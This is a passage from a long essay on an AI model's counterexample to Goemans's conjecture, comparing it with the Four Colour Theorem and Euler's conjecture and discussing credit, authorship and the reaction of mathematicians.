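and multiplying the demands by 15 gives the whole numbers in his post. The choice of $q$ was not especially delicate. With the same $\beta$ and $r$, any value between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$ would have worked.

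The model then set the prices so that every shipment would cost the same if sent entirely by its paid path, 30 in Rybin's version. It gave no reason for this choice in the public chat. Ge and colleagues later proved that equal full costs always work on this network when the other conditions hold, so there was no need to search for prices. They also proved that the model's three inequalities, which it had presented only as sufficient in the chat, are necessary as well for symmetric examples of this kind.

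This part of the work is hard to attribute to luck. The model reduced a problem with many free parameters to one with three, then wrote down conditions that turned out to describe every solution of that form. A good graduate student could have done the same if given the network, but the model both found the network and did this work within 88 minutes.

### One in 1.2 million

Ge and colleagues argue that the example's small size makes it look easier to find than it was. Their best-known figure, calculated on Rybin's network, assumes that somebody already has the right arrangement of arcs and knows which three should cost money. This person picks everything else at random: the relative sizes of the shipments, which shipment goes to which terminal, how much of each travels free, and the three prices. About one in 1.2 million of these choices would give a counterexample.

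That is hopeless by hand, but testing one choice involves only eight routings, so a simple program could test several million in minutes and would probably find a counterexample. The figure therefore doesn't show that a computer search on the right network would have been difficult.

It also describes an unusually bad way to search, because choosing prices at random wastes nearly all of the effort. For Rybin's exact demands and fractional flow, the formula that Ge and colleagues use implies that only about one in 222 sets of prices works. Somebody could have the correct network, shipments and fractional flow, and still discard them because the prices they tried didn't work. The model's first-round test avoids this by checking all prices at once.

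Using whole numbers also makes the search easier. With demands of 15, 10 and 15, there are 16 × 11 × 16 = 2,816 ways to divide the shipments between the two paths in whole units. Four of them satisfy the exact conditions for a counterexample, with free amounts of 5, 4 and 5 (as in Rybin's post); 4, 5 and 4; 5, 3 and 6; or 6, 3 and 5. A program that wasn't given the demands could try every whole number up to 10 for each one, with every whole-unit division, in 274,625 steps. It would find the example with demands of 9, 7 and 9 that GPT-5.6 Pro later produced for Ge and colleagues.

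Symmetry makes an even bigger difference. If one picks $\beta$, $r$ and $q$ at random between 0 and 1 and sets equal full costs, about one choice in 70 satisfies the model's three conditions. The network is the same as in the 1.2 million estimate, but the search is now easy enough to do by hand in an afternoon.

The hard part was finding the network. Ge and colleagues count $2^{42}$ (about 4.4 trillion) ways to place one-way arcs among seven labelled vertices. Listing the vertices in a fixed order and allowing only forward arcs leaves $2^{21}$ (about 2.1 million), including Rybin's network.

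Ge and colleagues call a direct search of this kind impractical. It certainly would be if one sampled all the numbers at random for each network. But 2.1 million networks is a manageable number for a computer, and many can be skipped because they are relabeled copies of others, have a terminal that cannot be reached, or offer no choice of path. A specialist who wrote a careful program, with the exact test for prices and a small range of whole-number demands, might well have found the counterexample.

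That specialist would have needed to know that seven vertices were enough, and nobody did. The same count rises from 2.1 million with seven vertices to 268 million with eight and about 69 billion with nine. A search that stopped at six would have missed Rybin's network, and whoever ran it might reasonably have taken the failure as further support for the conjecture.

Something similar happened with the Merzon–Smirnov conjecture, which concerns a family of polynomials used in combinatorics. The University of Virginia's *Mathematicians Outperform AI in Solving a Combinatorics Problem* (2026) describes how Petrov, Anderson and Panova disproved it that spring. The first counterexample appeared at size 17, just beyond the range of earlier exhaustive searches, and they needed better computation and new theory to find it.

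### Could a person have found it?

Ge and colleagues conclude that Rybin's search lay between blind enumeration and a construction guided by theory. While looking for a network, the model was much closer to enumeration, trying thousands of candidates and learning a little from those that failed. Once it had the network, it worked more analytically. The researchers find the speed of this switch striking. They write that a person could in principle have done each step, but would have found it much harder to keep going for so long across so many possibilities.

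That is a fair reading of the chat, although the most important transition is missing from it. This reading also explains why both sides could find support in the same five hours. The sceptics were right that much of the work was trial and error. But a program that only enumerated networks would not have produced the symmetric form or its three conditions, or rewritten its approach after the modules failed.

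Ge and colleagues afterwards developed a far more efficient method, which starts with a tree and adds shortcuts. They suggest that if somebody had formulated it before July 2026, a human researcher could plausibly have found a counterexample fairly quickly. Their later experiment supports this, since the model used the method to find thousands of counterexamples in about an hour.

They also acknowledge their hindsight, since they developed the method already knowing that the conjecture was false. A researcher in 2020 would not have known this. Starting with the smallest cases, that researcher would mostly have failed, because few arrangements with three terminals can work, and could sensibly have stopped after a few weeks.

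Expectations probably mattered too. Every special case that specialists had settled before July supported Goemans's conjecture, which gave them a reason to work on proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the same pattern in the unit distance problem. Most experts agreed with Erdős and tried to prove him right. Even the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to try such a tedious approach without some hint that it would work. The mathematicians who checked the unit distance result were struck by the model's patience.

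Patience, rather than genius, explains a good deal of the result. GPT-5.6 Pro had no career to protect and no other project waiting, so it could spend three hours on failed constructions after Rybin typed a few sentences asking it to. Whether that was a major feat depends partly on whether one is judging the network it found or how little effort it took to have a machine look for it.

The most defensible view is that the counterexample was within human reach and that finding it was still an achievement. Whether the search was lucky is harder to assess. Someone would have to give the same four prompts to the same model many times, without access to anything published after 21 July, and count how often it succeeds. Rybin's chat is only one run, and the later runs by Ge and colleagues don't help because they all started from his example.

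### The attempts that nobody announced

A single success is also weak evidence of how often such requests succeed. Suppose a thousand people each give a model a different open problem and it solves one in a hundred. Ten of them will post something remarkable on X, and the other 990 will probably post nothing. Readers would see the same ten posts if far fewer people had tried and the success rate were much higher.

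This matters most for Zucker's suggestion that anyone could repeat Rybin's approach on every open problem. Anyone could try, and Hempstead's result shows that a user doesn't always need to know the field. But Hempstead let the model choose from a long list, so it could pick whichever conjecture looked weakest. Rybin's success is more informative because he had chosen his problem years earlier and did not switch to an easier one when the first three answers fell short.

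His earlier failures with o1 and o3 are known only because he mentioned them in an interview. They suggest that persistence alone was not enough and that the newer model was better at the task, although the earlier models may have had much less time.

Another mathematician, Phillip Kerger, described a similar history on Hacker News. He had given his own open problem to each new model as it came out, and GPT-5.6 was the first to solve it. One user, throwaway1707, suggested without proof that OpenAI might have noticed Kerger working on the problem, gathered training data for it, and trained the model to solve it. Kerger replied that he had no connection with the company.

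The same suspicion could apply to Rybin's problem, which he had also discussed with earlier models. The chat makes this less likely, because a model trained on the answer would probably not have tested more than 7,000 unsuitable networks first, or spent three further hours on constructions that failed. OpenAI also could not have put the answer into the training data unless somebody there had already found it.

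Companies' announcements, like users' posts, leave out the number of failed attempts. On 1 August, the programmer Simon Willison commented on ten mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000, and there had been no progress on the main question in any of the problems for at least ten years. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

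Failed searches do occasionally become public. When mathematicians disproved the Merzon–Smirnov conjecture in the spring, the University of Virginia reported that no automated system had found a counterexample. GPT-5.6 had not yet come out, so this doesn't show whether that model could have found one with five hours and four prompts. But the task was similar to Rybin's, a search for one object that breaks a general rule, and the failed attempts did not produce a famous chat.

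## The comparison with the Four Colour Theorem

Mathematicians argued over a computer's part in a famous result half a century before Rybin's post. In June 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the Four Colour Theorem, under which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Part of the proof was a computer calculation too long for anyone to repeat by hand, and some mathematicians doubted that such an argument was a proof.

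The Four Colour Theorem's fiftieth anniversary fell in the same summer as Rybin's announcement. *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (Rutherford, 2026), a set of slides for a study group, describes a geography lesson in England in the autumn of 1976. The teacher stated the theorem, proved a few months earlier, as fact and gave no proof.

Neither of the Australian explainers of July 2026 mentions the Four Colour Theorem. Spencer wrote about the cycle double cover proof, and Melissa Lee wrote about the Jacobian conjecture in Monash Lens. Two bloggers brought up the theorem in September. In *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, Cook (2026) used it to show that proving theorems with a computer's help is not new. Two days later, Lemire (2026) published *The four-colour theorem was only the start*, a reply to an open letter in which influential mathematicians had objected to OpenAI's conduct.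 His title presents the 1976 proof as the forerunner of the AI results that had upset them.

The 1976 proof is a poor precedent for Rybin's network, although Cook is right about the history and Lemire's title is fair for AI mathematics as a whole.

### How Appel and Haken proved it

The strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe, who published a supposed proof in 1879. If some maps needed five colours, removing any region from the smallest of them would leave a map that needs at most four. If the region can always be put back without needing a fifth colour, no map needs five colours and the theorem is true.

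Kempe knew that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. If the rest of the map is already coloured and this region has three neighbours, a fourth colour is free for it. Four neighbours are harder, because they may be red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the uncoloured region. Kempe looked at the group made up of the red neighbour and every red or green region connected to it through other red or green regions. If the group doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it makes red available for the uncoloured region. If it does, the group and the uncoloured region together form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's group makes blue available.

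For a region with five neighbours, Kempe needed two colour swaps at once. Percy Heawood noticed 11 years later that the two swaps could interfere and give neighbouring regions the same colour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, nobody ever repaired the five-neighbour case directly. A correct proof needed a much longer list of small arrangements of regions, called configurations. Every map has to contain at least one configuration on the list, and each configuration has to be reducible, meaning that it can't occur in a smallest map that needs five colours.

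Appel and Haken cut the list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482, and used the university's computers to show that each was reducible. Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* reports that this took more than 1,000 hours of computing time. No computer could have checked the infinitely many maps one at a time, so the proof depended on the mathematicians reducing them to a finite list.

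For the most part, people did the thinking in 1976 and the computer did the checking. But Appel and Haken recalled in a 1977 article that their program, after two years of improvements, had begun to combine the tricks they had given it into strategies that surprised them and were often cleverer than their own. They also did an enormous amount of checking by hand to show that every map contains at least one of the configurations on their list.

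### Why mathematicians were uneasy

Some early objections were about hardware. Ellen Gethner, a mathematician at the University of Colorado, Denver, told Quanta Magazine that people worried a power surge would make the computer miss the one configuration that would have ruined the proof. Computers at the time stored information on magnetic material woven by hand into a mesh of wires, so the worry was more reasonable than it sounds now.

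The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made a deeper objection in 1979, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He thought mathematicians expected a proof to be convincing, possible to write out in a formal logical language, and surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that each step follows. Nobody could do this with the calculation behind the Four Colour Theorem.

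Tymoczko accepted that the theorem was true, but he argued that anyone who did so was relying partly on the outcome of an experiment, namely running a program on a machine that experience had shown to be reliable. Physicists routinely justify their beliefs this way, but mathematicians had thought that they themselves did not. He concluded that if the Four Colour Theorem was a theorem, the meaning of "proof" had changed.

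Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars with a colleague called Simon, a genius who at first proves his results in the ordinary way. Later, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs he says are too long to print but which he has verified himself. The other mathematicians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they accept them all because Simon is so good, and they cite "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko thought this was no longer mathematics. In his view, an appeal to a computer has the same form and differs only because there is good evidence that computers are reliable.

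Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied the following year that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. In his view, a proof that nobody can survey may still be a good proof, and the computer is just a new means of checking it. Teller seems right about the word "proof", but somebody who can't survey a proof still needs another reason to believe that it is correct.

### How the proof won acceptance

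Most mathematicians eventually accepted the proof, helped by a second one in 1997. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used the same general approach with only 633 configurations. They gave two reasons for starting again. One was that nobody could verify the computer's part of the 1976 proof by hand. The other, which popular accounts tend to leave out, was that the part meant for hand checking was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it either.

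In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished a version of the 1997 argument in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. This settled most of the remaining doubts about correctness, because the software checked both the reasoning about maps and the long calculation. A reader still has to trust Coq's small core and the definitions, as with the Isabelle check of Rybin's network.

A third computer proof appeared online in March 2026, after nearly ten years of work by six researchers. It uses more configurations than earlier proofs, 8,202 in all, and Quanta Magazine quotes Gonthier's remark that the team seemed to have "used electricity liberally". But many of these configurations can be reduced at the same time without interfering with one another, which makes colouring a map much faster. The 1997 method takes about $n^2$ steps for a map with $n$ regions, and the new one takes about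 $n \log n$. Ignoring constant factors, a map with a million regions would take roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The organisers of the FOCS conference, where Dinitz and colleagues presented their theorem in 1998, scheduled the new proof for November.

Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, would still like a proof without a computer, and says he will never stop thinking about it. He is dissatisfied because nobody has a short explanation of why four colours are enough, even after fifty years and three computer proofs, and not because he is worried about errors.

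### Where the comparison breaks down

Tymoczko's argument hardly applies to Rybin's network, because a reader can survey the whole disproof in minutes. If Simon had produced this result in Tymoczko's Mars example, any colleague could have confirmed it with a pencil instead of relying on "Simon says".

The 1976 proof of the Four Colour Theorem relied partly on a computer calculation, so an electrical fault could have left a gap in it. Rybin's disproof does not rely on the model's search in this way.

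The most obvious reason for the difference is that Appel and Haken had to exclude every possible exception, while the model had to find only one. This is only part of the explanation, because a counterexample can also be very hard to check. In April 1975 the puzzle columnist Martin Gardner printed a map of 110 regions in *Scientific American* and claimed that it needed five colours. It was an April Fool's joke, and readers could expose it by sending in a colouring with four. If the map had really needed five, confirming it would have meant ruling out every way to colour 110 regions with four colours, of which there are about $10^{66}$ before any shortcuts. Rybin's network is easy to check because it leaves so few possibilities to rule out.

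The later work on Goemans's conjecture is slightly more like Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the Four Colour Theorem. Ge and colleagues relied on a program to check their thousands of further counterexamples, and it is unlikely that anyone will repeat all of those checks by hand. But a sceptic can test any one of those networks on its own, and a single valid counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. Checking one configuration from Appel and Haken's list would not settle whether the Four Colour Theorem is true.

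Other AI results of 2026 make better counterparts to the 1976 proof, though they differ widely from one another. The cycle double cover theorem is close to the Four Colour Theorem in subject. Spencer describes the networks that held up progress on it for decades, which Gardner named snarks because they were so hard to find. Snarks are difficult because three colours are not enough to colour their links so that links that meet always have different colours. Peter Guthrie Tait showed in 1880 that the Four Colour Theorem is equivalent to the claim that nobody can draw a snark on a flat page without links crossing. But the AI proof of the cycle double cover theorem is two pages long and uses ideas that mathematicians had known since the 1980s, so specialists can read and check it in the ordinary way.

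The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is at the other extreme. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge announced it on 20 November in four pages, with a formal proof of 17 million lines in the proof assistant Lean. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. In an NPR broadcast, *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether anyone will ever understand it. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the Four Colour Theorem raised the same problem on a smaller scale. One improvement is that anyone with enough computing power can have Lean check the whole formal proof again, whereas Appel and Haken's first readers had to trust a special-purpose program on a university computer.

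Rybin's network and the Four Colour Theorem drew one complaint in common, that people can know a result is true without knowing why. Ge and colleagues had supplied the reason for Goemans's conjecture by November, while Thomassen is still waiting for one for the Four Colour Theorem. In both cases people also argued about how much credit the machine deserved. The 2026 case is more extreme, because Appel and Haken spent years working out what their program should do, while Rybin typed 58 words.

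### A closer precedent from 1966

Ten years before Appel and Haken's announcement, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to disprove a conjecture by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. Euler had noticed that two cubes never add up to a cube, though three can, as in $3^3 + 4^3 + 5^3 = 6^3$. He proposed that the pattern continues, so that it takes at least four fourth powers to make a fourth power, at least five fifth powers to make a fifth power, and so on. (All the numbers have to be positive whole numbers.) Lander and Parkin found four fifth powers that are enough:

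$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the four terms on the left and adding them: $14{,}348{,}907 + 4{,}182{,}119{,}424 + 16{,}105{,}100{,}000 + 41{,}615{,}795{,}893 = 61{,}917{,}364{,}224 = 144^5$. The published paper is famous for being two sentences long, so the way the result was announced also resembles Rybin's post.

| | Euler's conjecture, 1966 | Four Colour Theorem, 1976 | Goemans's conjecture, 2026 |
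|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Disproved | Proved | Disproved |
| The computer's task | Find four numbers | Show that 1,482 configurations are reducible | Find a network |
| Who planned the work | Lander and Parkin | Mainly Appel and Haken | Mainly GPT-5.6 Pro |
| What a reader has to check | One sum | A long argument and over 1,000 hours of computing | Eight routings |

The 1966 search also gives some support to those who asked why nobody had run an ordinary program on Goemans's conjecture. Euler's conjecture had stood for nearly two centuries, and a direct search disproved it once a fast enough machine existed. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers below 144 if repeats are allowed, which is far too many for a person to check but manageable for a 1960s computer.

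The biggest difference between the two cases is that Lander and Parkin had an obvious list to search. Every candidate was a set of whole numbers, so they could start with the smallest and work upwards. Goemans's conjecture offered no list that obvious, so GPT-5.6 Pro had to choose what to try. Because their search was orderly, Lander and Parkin could also report that theirs was the smallest example with four fifth powers. The model's scattered trials could not show whether a smaller network would also disprove the conjecture.

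Euler's conjecture about fourth powers took another two decades, and a bare search was not enough. Noam Elkies disproved it in 1988 with the theory of elliptic curves, a type of equation that number theorists study closely. His first example involved numbers in the millions. Roger Frye then used Elkies's theory to narrow a computer search and found the smallest one:

$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.$$

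With Goemans's conjecture the search came first and the theory followed, but the theory then made further searches easier in much the same way.

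## Credit and the purpose of mathematicians

Credit for Rybin's network is harder to assign than credit for disproving Euler's conjecture for fourth powers, because GPT-5.6 Pro did most of the planning as well as the calculating. In the Euler case, Elkies supplied the theory and Frye ran the search, and nobody disputes that the credit belongs to them rather than their computers.

Headlines in July credited Rybin, ChatGPT or both, but specialists have mostly named the network after Rybin. Ge and colleagues refer to "Rybin's counterexample" and "Rybin's topology" throughout their paper, although they explain at the start that the counterexample came from an interaction with ChatGPT. They also write that Rybin "announced" it, as do Ramos and colleagues. The verb is a careful choice because it identifies who made the network public without specifying who found it.

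### Rybin, the model and the earlier researchers

The case for crediting Rybin rests on what he did before and after the five hours of computation. He picked this conjecture out of thousands of open problems and returned to it on and off for six years. He asked for a counterexample when published results suggested the conjecture could be proved, and he asked again each time the model failed to find one. Then he posted the network with a link to the entire chat, which made the counterexample useful to others. The chat is also the best evidence for crediting the model, because it shows how little of the mathematics was his.

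That evidence is strong, because Rybin's four prompts contained almost no mathematics and the model came up with the test for candidates, the arrangement of arcs, the three conditions and the prices. If a supervisor had sent a doctoral student four emails like these and the student had replied with the network, most mathematicians would name it after the student. Bérczi and colleagues credit the result to Rybin "assisted by AI", but judging by the chat, it would be more accurate to describe the model as the main contributor and Rybin as the assistant.

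The people who worked on the problem before either of them also have a claim to credit. The network has only nine arcs and a few small whole numbers. It matters because Goemans asked whether keeping shipments whole ever has to cost more, and because the 1999 theorem had fixed the allowance at $D$. If he had asked about an allowance one unit larger, Rybin's numbers would not have been a counterexample. Later specialists sustained interest in the question by proving special cases, and the model may well have drawn on their papers.

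Credit for the false conjecture is also oddly assigned, since its popular name includes Dinitz and Garg, who did not propose it.

"Rybin's counterexample" is still a reasonable name for the network, since a name can't record every contribution. It misleads only readers who infer from it who did the mathematics.

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, would divide the credit more strictly. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Guo proposes giving no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The author would keep credit for indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, finding a decisive reformulation, creating concepts or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Rybin would then get credit for choosing the problem but not for the construction. Even the credit for choosing the problem is somewhat doubtful,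 since Hempstead got a result by letting the model choose a conjecture from a list.

Under Guo's rule, the same paper would earn less credit if a committee judged it a year later, because standard tools can reproduce more with every new model. If Rybin had found the network with pencil and paper in 2020, a committee applying the rule today might give him almost no credit for it. That seems wrong as a judgment of what he would have achieved, though the rule may be a sensible way to decide whom to hire now.

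Critics disputed how much credit the company Cognition deserved for follow-up results from its AI agent, Devin. An agent is software that lets a language model carry out a task in many steps, and the model may belong to another company. The critics said that Devin's results came from calls to other companies' models. If so, those models did the mathematics, and Cognition could claim credit only for how it had used them.

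What a model is given to work with can evidently matter a good deal. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, the same GPT-5.6 Pro found new kinds of network when it had their theory, but returned a lightly disguised copy of Rybin's network when it didn't. Readers can judge this only if they know which model was used, and Rybin named his in the original post.

### Who may sign a paper

Most publishers don't accept an AI model as an author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, traces this rule to the Committee on Publication Ethics, which reasons that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. Under that rule, Rybin could be listed as the author of a journal article about the network but would have to mention ChatGPT elsewhere in it.

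AI companies have assigned credit in their own way. The technical paper on Erdős's unit distance problem lists "OpenAI" as its only author. When the blog named the OpenAI researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected. He said the whole company had achieved the result and it was wrong to single out the people who worked on the last stage. The blogger agreed with him about that paper but expected harder cases to follow.

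Rybin used a model that hundreds of other people had built, but he did not work for OpenAI, and as far as the public record shows, nobody there had asked the model about Goemans's conjecture. Crediting the result to the company alone would have left out the person who cared about the problem.

Quanta Magazine reported in November, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, that Anthropic goes further than OpenAI and lists its model Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for people. The International Mathematical Union endorses the declaration, according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. The seven-vertex network could therefore appear under the name of Rybin, OpenAI or GPT-5.6 Pro, depending on the convention.

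Mathematicians also disagree among themselves. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. The blogger defends the declaration on the ground that "the humanity of authorship" is a political position, not a consequence of some universal definition of an author.

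That is a more honest defence than the appeal to responsibility, at least for a result like Rybin's. Responsibility matters when readers have to trust somebody, because if a long proof has a gap, they need a person who will answer questions and withdraw the paper if necessary. Readers of Rybin's post could check eight routings themselves. The publishers' reason for excluding AI is therefore weakest for small counterexamples, which were the results that made the headlines in July.

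Rules about disclosure cause less trouble, and mathematicians are quickly getting used to disclosing AI use. The research group Epoch AI counted acknowledgments of AI use in mathematics preprints, and Abrishami reports a rise from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In 6 per cent of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some AI contribution, according to Quanta's article on authorship. Part of the increase may come from people disclosing AI use that they previously wouldn't have mentioned.

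Guo suggests that authors should disclose what the tools did, such as searching the literature or looking for counterexamples, rather than advertise a product. Rybin disclosed far more by linking to the chat. Unfortunately, few others have copied him. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, it published the prompts for only ten.

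One story shows why some mathematicians are suspicious when a company offers to share credit. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told the Korean news site iNews24 he had heard that OpenAI picked up a rumour about someone's research at a conference, solved the problem with an internal model and offered to share authorship with the mathematician who had long been working on it. The mathematician reportedly refused at once. Jeong (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* ("AI that uses mathematics as a benchmark is a serious problem"), reports this only as hearsay, and nothing similar happened with Goemans's conjecture.

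### A new tool for mathematicians

Much of the argument over what mathematicians are for concerns AI in general rather than Rybin's network. Rybin, Zucker, and Ge and colleagues discuss the network directly. But the September declaration by 25 Fields medallists doesn't mention a particular result, the October survey of young mathematicians covered AI in general, and the essays published from August onwards mostly discuss AI results as a whole. The arguments in these sources apply to the network as one example among hundreds, and some fit it rather badly.

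Rybin was among the optimists. He said in July that mathematicians would not become unnecessary any time soon, and HSE titled its interview with him after a similar idea, that AI lets researchers tackle more complex and important problems. His own case fits this only in part, because the problem was important to him but in July he mostly handed it over to ChatGPT.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT also think that AI will not make mathematicians obsolete. But in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they write that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They argue that mathematicians could not go on working in the old way even if progress stopped today.

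They expect the end of what they call "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on being first and on a list of publications. They would assess people on their understanding, judgment and ability to communicate. When hiring, universities would give more weight to talks, discussions, mentoring and oral examinations, and would no longer decide on papers alone.

A committee that followed this advice would give little weight to a correct network and 58 words of prompting. It would ask the candidate to explain at the blackboard why no two shipments can travel free together, and what happens with four shipments. Rybin might do very well, given his doctorate and his years with the problem, but the committee could not tell that from his post alone.

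Others accept that AI is useful but dislike how people use it. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing, says in the IMA article that AI offers fantastic possibilities as a "research assistant" for honest and competent users. She thinks such use is a small part of what is going on and calls the rest "a total mess".

### Training and careers

On 23 July, the day after Rybin's post, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, told a press conference in Philadelphia that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the speed of AI progress had made him worried about safety and pessimistic about mathematics as a profession.

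Hampshire, in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, describes "a profound spiritual crisis" after about a week in which language models produced several counterexamples to important conjectures. The essay deliberately doesn't list them, but the description fits the second half of July, so Rybin's network may have contributed. In August, Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* quoted Hampshire's phrase as a sign of real anxiety among mathematicians.

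Individual reactions like these don't show how common the feeling is. The best evidence comes from a small questionnaire that three graduate students at MIT had planned in support of a letter to their department. It spread much further, and Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, published anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. They argue that Fields medallists, AI companies and established professors had done most of the talking, although people at the start of their careers had the most to lose.

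About 70 per cent of the 268 respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 per cent expected getting an academic post to be harder. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood has probably not improved since.

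More than half of the respondents who use AI in their research said that they don't like using it, according to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart: a survey from MIT's mathematics department") on the Chinese news site Phoenix. More than 60 per cent nevertheless pay for subscriptions themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spend 200 dollars a month on the top ChatGPT plan, often out of a student stipend. Phoenix attributes this mainly to a fear of falling behind in the race to publish. The tools may therefore be indispensable partly because other mathematicians use them.

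The survey doesn't support the claim in the rest of the Phoenix headline that AI has made 70 per cent of graduate students think of quitting. It asked whether the probability of staying had changed, so somebody who went from 95 per cent sure of staying to 85 per cent sure would be among the 70 per cent. The sample also included postdocs, and it was not random, because people passed the questionnaire to one another and worried people had more reason to fill it in. The survey shows that many young mathematicians are discouraged, but it doesn't measure how many will leave.

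Romero drew a bleaker conclusion in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), written for The Algorithmic Bridge. He presents the answers as signs of a dying field. Even if that diagnosis is premature, his title makes a reasonable point, that mathematics as a human activity could shrink if enough students leave, whether or not AI can replace them.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, LessWrong user djbinder (2026) compares mathematicians with professional Go players after a computer beat the world's best. Go players could carry on because their game is a contest between people. Mathematics is cumulative and a theorem stays proved, so nobody can now have the career-making experience of being the first to refute Goemans's conjecture.

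Kwon says that students are supposed to struggle with exercises, get frustrated and eventually find an idea of their own. With a language model, they can easily get one answer and never see that there were several. The Fields medallists make a similar argument about research. They often suggest problems to students mainly to develop their skills, and students lose that practice if an AI solves the problem. The loss would be small for a problem like Goemans's conjecture, which had already defeated specialists and would have been too hard for a first-year student. It would be greater for modest special cases, which students could easily have worked on.

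In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits that he fears for his own job, but he objects when mathematicians mix such fears up with the aim of mathematical research and its value in education. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to protect unsolved problems just to keep a familiar way of working. On that view, Rybin harmed nobody by having ChatGPT solve a problem that others might have enjoyed solving.

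### Solving problems without understanding them

The best-known statement of the case against the AI companies appeared on 11 September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog, 25 Fields medallists say that the companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve problems as a benchmark. The statement came a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems in the subject, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and could speed up genuine study, but they object to treating solutions as the goal.

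The medallists argue that mathematicians want to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena, but that understanding is hard to measure. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of it, because a person could hardly solve one without some new insight. Others then studied the insight, simplified it, lectured on it and eventually put it into textbooks. An AI model can now solve a problem without any person understanding anything new, so a solution is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

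Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) gives another reason mathematicians came to prize open problems. Solving one is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something new and interesting. With luck, the solution also provides a general technique.

Rybin's announcement is close to what the medallists complain about. It consisted of a picture, two costs and a link, with no explanation or references to earlier work. Ge and colleagues write that the counterexample settled the universal statement but left "the object that settled it" unexplained.

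Some of the damage the medallists fear did not happen, though. Mathematicians kept thinking about the problem after the answer was known. Within days, Afrasyab was asking which other conflicts a network could encode, and within four months Ge and colleagues had a theory. The answer alone also had some value, because specialists could stop trying to prove something false. Work on Goemans's conjecture seems to have been more productive after July than in the years before, when progress was slow.

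That depended on people willing to do the follow-up work, as the medallists emphasize. A few specialists could do it for one small network, but it is much less clear who will do it for 372 results released on a single day.

Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at Korea's Institute for Basic Science, works in an area close to Rybin's result. He told iNews24 that the declaration was timely. He sees more and more papers by people without mathematical training who used a language model to find a counterexample to some small problem. Often they don't understand the content, and the papers are unpleasant to read. He also worries about projects that run a model on a great many problems at once and publish the few successes. Jeong quotes him comparing this to cutting off the young shoots of mathematics and leaving a wasteland.

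Rybin does not fit Oum's description well, because he had a doctorate in a closely related field and had chosen one problem. Hempstead's result fits better.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures a week later, but it met with opposition. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the declaration's objections will become less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. People have long worked together to interpret such proofs, and he expects them to do the same with AI's results.

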